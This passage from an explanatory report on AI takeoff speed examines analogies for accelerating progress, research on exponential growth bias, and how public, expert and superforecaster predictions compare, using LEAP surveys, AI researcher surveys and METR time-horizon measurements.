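A fairly easy experiment could test whether these analogies change people's expectations. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a paragraph about electric factories, a paragraph about the Chicago pile, or neither, then ask how long AI would take to get from human level to superintelligence. They would also have to ask when human-level AI will arrive, because reading about factories' slow switch to electricity might simply make people expect everything later. People's answers about AI depend so much on wording that a difference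 between the groups wouldn't be surprising. Asking again a month later would show whether any difference lasted.

Until someone does this, the speeds below are what each comparison implies when taken literally, and the people who use these comparisons may mean something else.

| Comparison | Implied speed | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | About 40 years before productivity rises | Motors couldn't help firms reorganise, and AI might |
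| The internet | About two decades in homes, longer in business | It describes adoption and leaves out self-improvement |
| A nuclear chain reaction | Little happens below a threshold, then runaway growth | Nobody knows the threshold for AI or how long each round of improvement takes |
| The building of the atomic bomb | Seven years from discovery to first test | Physicists could measure how close they were |
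| Human evolution | A month or an hour, by Yudkowsky's conversion | There is only one case, and evolution wasn't selecting for technology |

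## How accelerating growth is explained to the public, and how well people follow it

Popular writers explain takeoff with doubling puzzles, a ladder of intelligence on which AI climbs past people, and stories that put a date on each step. The puzzles describe growth at a constant rate, but the ladder and the best-known dated story assume that the rate itself increases, as do most forecasts of a fast takeoff.

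### Lily ponds, chessboards and pennies

In the lily pond puzzle, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. The solver has to say when the patch covers half the lake. The answer is day 47, though day 24 is tempting. On day 40 the pads cover only 1/256 of the water, about 0.4%, and a person walking past would hardly notice them.

The same arithmetic applies to grains of rice on a chessboard, with one on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The first half of the board holds about 4.3 billion grains, and the full board about 18 quintillion. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (2024), the business researcher Nathan Meikle offers a choice between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times, and says the penny would be worth "more than 184 billion dollars".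 This is true, but the penny would grow to about $184 quadrillion, a million times that figure.

These puzzles show that growth can look harmless until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. But they specify both the doubling time and the size of the lake, and nobody can specify either for AI. *An Alternative Correct Answer to the Cognitive Reflection Test* notes that not even Victoria, the fastest-growing water lily, grows nearly as fast as the lilies in the puzzle. The pads also have to stop at the shore, so the puzzle illustrates both explosive growth and its limit.

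Most people can solve the lily pad puzzle, which asks how long a patch that doubles in size every day takes to cover half a lake if it covers the whole lake in 48 days. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, 79% of 149 people gave the correct answer, 47, and 15% answered 24. The puzzle is well known, so some of them may have seen it before.

Someone can solve the lily pad problem without learning anything about takeoff, because the pads' doubling time never gets shorter. Suppose the first doubling takes a day and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, a *k* of 0.9 in the formula from the first section. The same 48 doublings now take just under ten days, and a gardener who notices that half the lake is covered has about ten minutes to act instead of a day.

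### Tim Urban's ladder

*The AI Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part essay on the popular blog Wait But Why, explains accelerating growth. Kottke (2015), in *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, quotes the central step. An AI at the level of a "village idiot" works on improving its own intelligence until it reaches Einstein's level. It is now better at improving itself, so it makes bigger leaps, and these make still bigger leaps possible.

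Urban also draws intelligence as a staircase, in a passage quoted in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016). He says a chimp can never understand that people build skyscrapers, and that people would be just as unable to understand a machine two steps above them, even if it tried to explain itself. Compared with a machine near the top, he says, people would be like ants.

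The ladder analogy makes it easy to see why AI might not stop at the human level. The gap between a village idiot and Einstein looks enormous to people, but it may be small on a scale that starts with ants. An AI that took decades to reach the bottom of the human range might then cross the rest of it quickly. People who compare AI to a growing child, and so expect it to level off near human ability, have probably never considered this possibility.

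To get a fast takeoff from the picture, a reader has to accept that intelligence runs along one line, and that each gain in intelligence outweighs the extra difficulty of the next improvement. Urban assumes the second point, which is the one specialists dispute. The first has problems too. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, yet nobody would put squirrels on a higher step than humans. Today's AI is also hard to place on a single step. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which the nonprofit tracks what AI can do, describes AI's abilities as "jagged" compared with people's. METR expects the length of task that AI can manage to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

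Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, objects that stories of this kind start with a machine that can already build better machines and never explain how anyone would make it. He says he will start worrying about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody is close to cloning dinosaurs. The objection is fair, but Newport also relied on the claim that coding models struggled with anything beyond basic demos, which is out of date. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions a METR study which found that AI may have doubled the speed of AI progress at the developer Anthropic. A doubling would be far short of Urban's staircase, but it would mean that AI is already helping to build better AI.

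There is little evidence of how the essay affected its readers. Knowledge at Wharton counts Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among the blog's fans. Guan (2015) recommended the essay in *Wait But Why*, on the Future of Life Institute's website, as "a perfect primer for the layperson", and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, recorded it for its series of course readings. One reader wrote on Product Hunt that it turned their view of the future inside out, and then made a shorter version because the original is 23,532 words long. All of these responses come from people who liked the essay, and nobody seems to have asked readers, before and after reading it, how long they expected takeoff to last.

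### A story with dates

According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a 71-page document. The scenario's dates make an abstract argument easy to picture, since readers can work out how old their children would be at each step. The dates also let people check the story against events, which they can't do with an analogy like a staircase.

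Within months, readers were checking the scenario's forecasts against real results. One forecast curve showed the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time. It bent upwards even on a chart where steady doubling makes a straight line, and it reached four hours at the end of 2025. In August 2025 the forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported that METR's result for OpenAI's new model GPT-5 was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model that year would do eight times better. Another pointed out that the best score on a coding test was about 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month.

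The doubters were right about the year. The measured length was still 1.5 hours in April 2026 and rose to about three hours with a new model in May, so progress was more than four months behind the curve. That is a modest error in the timeline. Takeoff speed depends on whether each doubling takes less time than the last, and a story can be right about that even if its dates are wrong.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a harsher comparison, using figures on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, task lengths in the original scenario are 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times as long as Google's. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than in the scenario or the extrapolations. Part of this gap arises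 because test problems are tidier than real research, but the scenario is about messy research, so Naam's comparison is more relevant.

### How far off people's estimates are

After half a century of study, researchers agree that people underestimate growth at a constant rate. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Stango and Zinman, who define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". In other words, people see that something is growing but picture it adding a similar amount in each period.

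The research began in 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to forecast pollution from tables and graphs. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) recounts that people greatly underestimated the pollution with both. Later experiments found the same error with duckweed spreading across a pond and with retirement savings.

In Meikle's own experiment, 455 Americans estimated, without a calculator, how much an imaginary dollar in a bank would grow to after 20 and 40 years at a given yearly return. When the return was 10%, 61% of people guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. When it was 50%, everyone guessed too low for year 40. At that rate, the dollar becomes about $3,300 after 20 years and $11 million after 40, while the published errors imply typical guesses of roughly $40 and $135.

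The Covid-19 pandemic gave researchers a case of exponential growth that people cared about. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to guess how many cases the country had on each of the previous five days. On average, people underestimated the growth by 45.7%. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates rose too slowly rather than being too low throughout.

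Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording matters. They told 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. Each student read about the same outbreak in one of four ways:

| Students read that cases | And had to estimate | Median answer | Correct answer | Underestimated the growth |
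|---|---|---|---|---|
| grow by 26% a day | cases after 30 days | 15,000 | about 1 million | 90% |
| double every 3 days | cases after 30 days | 256,000 | about 1 million | 67% |
| grow by 26% a day | days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| double every 3 days | days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |

If the country had gained as many cases every day as it did on the first, it would have had about 8,600 after a month. The students in the top row gave estimates a little higher than that, but still far too low. Using doubling times brought the median answer much closer to the correct one, and asking for a date eliminated the median's error. This may be why so many people solve the lily pond puzzle, which gives a doubling time and asks for a day. Someone who solves it could still be very bad at estimating how many pads there will be next week.

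### What makes the error smaller

According to Lammers and colleagues, earlier researchers had little success in correcting people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Neither payment for accurate answers nor mathematical skill removed the bias. People who understood exponential growth least tended to be especially confident in their forecasts. Schonger and Sele found that students who knew that others underestimate such growth still underestimated it themselves.

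Lammers and colleagues got better results with two simple changes. They warned one group that many people picture steady growth, but that cases were doubling every three days. This group's guesses about the previous week curved upwards more than those of people who got no warning. In another study, all participants read the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. People who first estimated the number at four earlier points, three days apart, gave final estimates 173% higher than people who estimated only the final number. Both changes also raised support for social distancing.

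How well people predict growth also depends on the chart's scale. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people extended growth curves. They underestimated most when the curve showed a late stage of an epidemic on an ordinary scale, but came close to the right numbers on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the side multiplies the value by the same amount. METR's charts of AI progress often use a logarithmic scale, which may help readers more than the people sharing the charts realise. But a straight line on a logarithmic chart can make continued growth look inevitable.

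All of these experiments used growth with a fixed doubling time, which the researchers usually supplied. In an AI takeoff, the doubling time might shrink. People who mistake exponential growth for linear growth would presumably misjudge this faster growth even more, but none of these studies tested that.

### Whether the bias shapes beliefs about AI

Meikle argued that the bias makes people underestimate AI, and tested this in several ways in 2017 and 2018. In one study, Americans estimated when computers would first do various things, including four that computers had already done. The median answer was 2020 for beating a professional at poker, beating a human at matching images and scanning legal documents for errors, and 2030 for identifying types of cancer. Between 5% and 15% said that computers would never do them. But people can get these four wrong because they don't follow the news,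 since knowing what computers have already done doesn't require extrapolating growth.

Another study was a better test of the theory, and its results went against it. Meikle asked some of its 388 participants for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of a machine that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Their median was 2040, five years earlier than the 2045 given by AI experts in an older survey. For a 90% chance, the participants said 2055 and the experts said 2075. If growth bias dominated people's ideas about AI, their dates should have been later than the experts'. However, the experts could be wrong, and they had answered several years earlier.

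Meikle also looked at whether people reject conclusions they dislike. In a study of 802 people, participants chose how much more intelligent humans were than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers were improving. They were then shown how the two would compare after 50 years. Someone who said that humans were 1,000 times as intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year would learn that computers would end up about 600,000 times as intelligent as humans. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement with their own result was 4.29, versus 4.54 in a version that compared computers with chimpanzees. Among people who chose the faster growth rates, the gap was wider, at 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees.

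People seem slightly less willing to accept that a machine will pass them than that it will pass a chimpanzee, but the average answers to both questions were above the midpoint of the scale, towards agreement. Those who disagreed weren't necessarily contradicting themselves, because they had said only how fast computers improve each year now. The assumption that this rate would continue for half a century came from the survey, not from them.

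Unwelcome consequences had a clearer effect. Meikle asked people how far they agreed with four predictions, such as that robots would be capable of most human tasks by 2060. Agreement across the four averaged 4.16. It was 4.15 when the predictions came with benefits, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and 3.66 when they came with harms, such as mass unemployment. A final study of 909 people tested whether bad news would make people underestimate fast growth even more, and found no evidence that it did.

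### An eight-month doubling and a ten-year wait

In its spring 2026 survey, LEAP asked people about the same quantity at two points, which allows a more direct check. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks, gives the same tasks to AI, and fits a curve relating AI's chance of success to the time a human needs. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long AI works on the tasks, since AI is typically several times faster than people on tasks it completes.

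When the survey opened on 20 April, this horizon was 1.5 hours. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours, exactly one doubling in 8.4 months. Going from 3 hours to 8 takes another 1.4 doublings, since 2 to the power of 1.4 is about 8/3. At 8.4 months each, they take a year, so AI would reach 8 hours around the end of 2027. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for that date, the public's median was 2037. The same steps for all three groups give:

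| | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time | 8 hours at that rate | Median date given for 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 8.4 months | End of 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7.1 months | September 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 6.9 months | September 2027 | 2028 |

The groups give similar forecasts for 2026 but differ after that. The public's date is about ten years later than its own short-term forecast implies, the experts' is about three years later, and the superforecasters' is about one year later.

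These are medians of separate questions, so only the individual answers would show how many people were inconsistent. The same is true of the dates for human-level AI and superintelligence.

The short-term forecasts soon looked low. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already more than the public had expected for the whole year. Specialists who knew the trend have also forecast too low, including Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra puts the pace from 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, close to what the three groups implied. Newsroom America, however, gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April becomes 6.4 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in February 2027.

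By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Its November update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while AI remained weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful.

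### Bias, or a slowdown that people expect

The Foundation for American Innovation blames repeated underestimates of AI on "exponential blindness". The arithmetic of the LEAP answers doesn't fit that explanation, although they look like an example of it. Someone with exponential growth bias replaces a curve with a straight line, so their date for an 8-hour horizon should fall on that line. The public expected the horizon to gain 1.5 hours in 8.4 months. At that rate, the remaining 5 hours would take 28 months.

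| | 8 hours on a straight line | Median date given | Doubling time needed after 2026 to match that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | April 2029 | 2037 | about 7 years |
| Experts | September 2028 | 2030 | nearly 3 years |
| Superforecasters | July 2028 | 2028 | 15 months |

The last column assumes that AI reaches 8 hours in the middle of the year named. The superforecasters' date is about where a straight line would put it. The public's date is eight years later than that line gives, so treating the curve as a straight line explains less than a year and a half of the ten-year gap. To expect 3 hours in 2026 and 8 hours in 2037, someone must think that progress will almost stop. The form of the question also makes this bias less likely, because Schonger and Sele found that people do best when they have to say how long something will take. However, their students knew the growth rate, while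 LEAP's respondents had to estimate it.

Perhaps many people didn't connect the two questions. People forecasting a figure for December would naturally start from the current one and add a bit. When asked about AI doing a full day's programming, they may instead imagine a machine that replaces programmers and answer with whatever year they associate with that.

Expecting a slowdown is also reasonable, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR accepts this but says it has seen no sign of slowing, and that steady doubling fits the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line. But doublings may not all be equally hard. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes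 to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Extrapolating from progress in the easier range would have given too optimistic a forecast for the harder one.

So far, though, the harder stretch hasn't slowed AI down much. The 80% horizon went from 25 minutes with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026, almost three doublings in nine months. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough. Measurement problems can't account for a decade either. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or ten months at the public's rate.

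The question was about a benchmark, but respondents who pictured ordinary office work had more reason to give a late date. Naam's figures for OpenAI suggest that AI manages tasks only 1/33 as long in real research as on the benchmark. If so, it is about five doublings behind, which at 8.4 months each adds three and a half years and moves the date to the middle of 2031. Growth would still have to slow markedly to push the date to 2037, and Naam's data do show slower growth inside OpenAI than the benchmark trend predicts.

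The same expectation of slow progress can turn out to be right in other cases, so a later date than the experts' isn't proof of bias. In a pilot for Meikle's dissertation, 100 Americans said that self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States by 2055. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, had told Meikle 2025 or 2030, and described his forecast as more pessimistic than those of most experts. 2025 has passed, and people still do nearly all the driving.

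Researchers could separate the explanations by asking each person when AI will reach 4, 8 and 16 hours. Someone who expects steady doubling should leave equal gaps between the dates. Someone who expects straight-line growth should make the second gap twice as long as the first, and someone who expects progress to fade should make it longer still. A person might have good reasons to expect straight-line growth, so the researchers would then have to show everyone the dates that steady doubling gives and ask whether they want to change their answers. People who had misjudged the arithmetic should move their dates a long way, while people who expect a slowdown should change theirs little and be able to say what will cause it.

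## Public and expert expectations compared

Experts expect faster AI progress than the public does on most questions that both groups have answered, but the typical member of either group doubts that takeoff would be fast. Their views on takeoff are the hardest to compare, because AI researchers have been asked about it since 2012 and the public mostly hasn't.

### The odds AI researchers give an intelligence explosion

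*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports two surveys of people who had published in leading AI venues, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Some respondents read an argument for an intelligence explosion: if AI does nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this loop could make progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In both years the median respondent gave the argument an "even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct.

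Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to assume that human-level AI exists, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to say what would follow. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had put a similar question to 170 specialists in 2012 and 2013. The median answers were:

| After human-level AI, the chance of | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
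|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress (Grace and colleagues) | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions (Grace and colleagues) | 10% | 60% |
| AI far better than every person in most professions (Müller and Bostrom) | 10% | 75% |

The middle row comes closest to a forecast of takeoff speed. It shows a 10% chance of a takeoff lasting two years or less, a 50% chance of one lasting between two and thirty years, and a 40% chance of a longer one or none. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median researcher didn't expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

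If superintelligence had the same chance of arriving in every year after human-level AI, a 10% chance within two years would mean a 79% chance within thirty. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an estimate close to that. The later researchers said 60%, so they seem to think the yearly chance falls the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, perhaps because a long wait would suggest a lasting obstacle.

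These views have been fairly stable. The medians in the first two rows were the same in 2016, except that the 60% was then 50%. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the year by which researchers saw an even chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median answers about the speed of takeoff after that point did not change.

The estimates depended heavily on who answered. Two of the four groups surveyed had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised. The medians were 15% and 90% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, compared with 5% and 50% among the most-cited AI authors. The first group gave 72 of the responses and the second gave 29, so the overall 75% leans towards the views of people who had already chosen to work on the subject.

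Experts are also as sensitive to wording as everyone else. In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of existing gave a date 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for probabilities by fixed years implied a date 34 years away.

METR reported a more recent and much smaller pilot soon after OpenAI released GPT-5. In it, 8 people with experience in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. This meant that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines bigger computers and better methods in one number, the extra computing power that the old methods would have needed to match the new model. The median expert gave such an acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster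 gave it 8%.

Those figures converged when METR asked both groups to suppose that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts then said 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. They still disagreed widely about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling in a single year, the experts' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. With only 18 participants, these results are tentative, but they suggest that people can agree about how fast AI will improve and still expect very different consequences.

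### Where the public expects less

LEAP allows the most direct comparison, because experts and the public answered identical questions. From its first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues selected 68 forecasts where a higher number clearly meant either more or less progress. The public predicted less progress than experts in 71% of these forecasts and more in 21%, with no clear difference in 9%. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, each with several dates or percentiles, so they aren't 68 independent pieces of evidence.

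| Median forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| US working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in self-driving cars, 2030 | 20% | 12% |
| Best AI score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, 2030 | 75% | 50% |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs AI discovered, 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Share of new-drug sales from drugs AI discovered, 2040 | 25% | 15% |

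Expert and public forecasts overlap far more than one would guess from the medians. Leaving out ties, a randomly chosen expert gives a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public only 58% of the time.

The drug forecasts follow the same pattern as the task-length forecasts in the previous section, with the public starting above the experts and ending below them. The public's medians imply a sixfold rise in 13 years, or a doubling about every five years, while the experts' imply a sixteenfold rise, or a doubling every 3.3 years. This suggests that the public expects change to build up more slowly, rather than simply being unimpressed by AI.

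Forecasting skill doesn't seem to explain the difference. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who hadn't, and neither group consistently expected more progress than the other. The gap also appears outside the United States. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, a study from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments. The experts consistently rated them as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did.

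Most of these questions are about the diffusion of AI, or about what it can do before it reaches human level. The answers show that the public expects a slower approach to takeoff than experts do, which is compatible with any view of how fast takeoff itself would be.

### Three scenarios for 2030

On one LEAP question the public came out slightly ahead. It gave three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

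| Scenario | What AI can do by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Slow | Write literature reviews like a capable PhD student, do half of freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, load a dishwasher in some homes |
| Moderate | Do almost all five-day freelance programming jobs, wash dishes as fast as people, drive anywhere people can |
| Rapid | Outdo every freelance programmer, write prize-worthy books, cut years of research to months or days |

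Murphy and colleagues initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, while the average member of the public gave it 26%. Experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, objected that the "slow" scenario was already ambitious. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, didn't expect a reliable household robot until 2032. Someone who thought AI would barely improve had to choose "slow" as the closest option, and might have raised their other estimates after reading that this was the low end. One of the LEAP researchers replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, and that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme possibilities.

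The second problem was that nobody had been asked for a probability. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030. The forum writer titotal showed why the two can't be swapped. Suppose a person thinks rapid progress has probability *p*. If it happens, a share *a* of the panel will call it rapid, and if it doesn't, a share *b* will call it rapid anyway. The share that person should expect is

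*A* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so that *p* = (*A* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

With *p* at 23%, *a* at 90% and *b* at 20%, the right answer to the question is 36%. Working backwards from the published averages, and keeping *a* at 90%, gives the beliefs behind them:

| Share who would say "rapid" even if it weren't (*b*) | Belief behind the experts' 23% | Belief behind the public's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26% | 29% |
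| 10% | 16% | 20% |
| 20% | 4% | 9% |

So the experts' 23% could mean that they gave rapid progress about a one-in-four chance, or that they had almost ruled it out. Many respondents probably never did this calculation. At least one superforecaster admitted answering as if the question asked for a probability, and members of the public seem even more likely to have done so.

By early December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute had corrected its report, which now gives the 23% as the share of panellists expected to say "rapid". The researchers defended the question because a forecast of what a panel will say can be scored for accuracy, unlike a private opinion about "rapid progress". They also noted that their main findings rested on many other questions. That is fair, but the public's three-point lead over the experts is too small to rely on given the doubt about what people were answering.

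A second survey makes the lead harder to dismiss. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used versions of the same scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026. The question was still which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match, but this time people answered with probabilities.

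| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists (69) | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Superforecasters (38) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| Public (401) | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The public again gave "rapid" more weight than economists or superforecasters did. The public may just have been less sure, since someone with no opinion would give each scenario 33%, and the public's answers were closer to that. The 52 AI professionals in the survey, from AI companies and policy institutes, disagreed most about the slow scenario. A quarter gave it 16.5% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

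People may also find a vivid description easier to believe than a number. LEAP's public group expected less than experts did on working hours and test scores, yet it thought three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth $10 billion by 2031, a year earlier than experts predicted.

### Rapid AI, ordinary growth

Karger and colleagues also asked how fast the American economy would grow, both overall and if the rapid scenario came true. These are the median forecasts for yearly growth in 2045–49, with the doubling time that follows from the second column:

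| | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Output would then double in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 18 years |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 16 years |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% | 13 years |

By Christiano's test, even a slow takeoff requires growth of about 19% a year. In the "rapid" scenario, every group in the table forecasts growth far below that, fifteen years or more after AI has learned to do years of research in months. The typical forecaster therefore expects no takeoff in that scenario, by the standard specialists use for a slow one.

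The public's forecast falls between those of economists and AI professionals, so the public isn't the most sceptical group on this question. Some AI professionals forecast growth above 10%, though their median was lower. Karger and colleagues calculated that experts disagree about the long-run economy mostly because they disagree about how very capable AI would affect it, rather than about how soon such AI will exist. METR's pilot suggested the same.

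In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. AI's capabilities grow fast but spread slowly, as cities and regulators allow them in one at a time. Someone with this view can expect very capable AI soon and still forecast 3.5% growth. The comparison doesn't cover how capable AI can become, which is the question takeoff concerns.

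### Forecasts that events overtook

In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median estimate was 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The survey closed on 15 September 2025.

Nearly a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month, in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the computer-checked proof in 88 hours.

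A single proof can't show that the experts were wrong to estimate a 20% chance, but its timing is more informative. If they had spread that 20% evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they would have given the first year about 4%. By the same calculation, the most confident quarter, who said 50% or more by 2030, would have given it at least 9%, so a proof that early would still have surprised many of them.

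Some of their reasons proved more accurate than others. Several confident experts cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that a solution was perhaps a year or a year and a half away. He was nearly right, though another company found one first. A doubter cited the president of the institute that awards the prizes, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems.

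AI researchers' forecasts two years earlier had been less accurate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the same paper, reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to have an even chance of solving such problems in 27 years. They expected this to take the longest of the survey's 39 tasks, but it took less than three years.

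The gap between public and expert expectations is even wider for mathematics. In LEAP's public group, 6% expected AI to have nearly mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030, compared with 23% of experts.

A programming forecast proved wrong even sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey that ended on 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

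This was less dramatic than it sounds. As a reader of the institute's post pointed out, the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. Earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two that no AI had solved before. The experts' forecast was still too low, but each problem moves the score by almost seven points, so luck can account for some of the gap.

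Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament also underestimated AI's progress on several tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, so knowing the field gave the experts no clear advantage.

All these forecasts are about what AI can do in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. They suggest that when the public expects less than the experts on such tasks, the public is probably further from the truth. They don't show that experts also underestimate how quickly AI will change the economy, and forecasts of self-driving cars have been too optimistic. They are also weak evidence about takeoff, because progress can be faster than expected all along without speeding up.

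### The dispute in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether progress is speeding up and whether AI is the cause. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

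Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out how uncertain that is:

| Basis for the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |
| Anthropic's own index of test results | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
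| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the result, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year.

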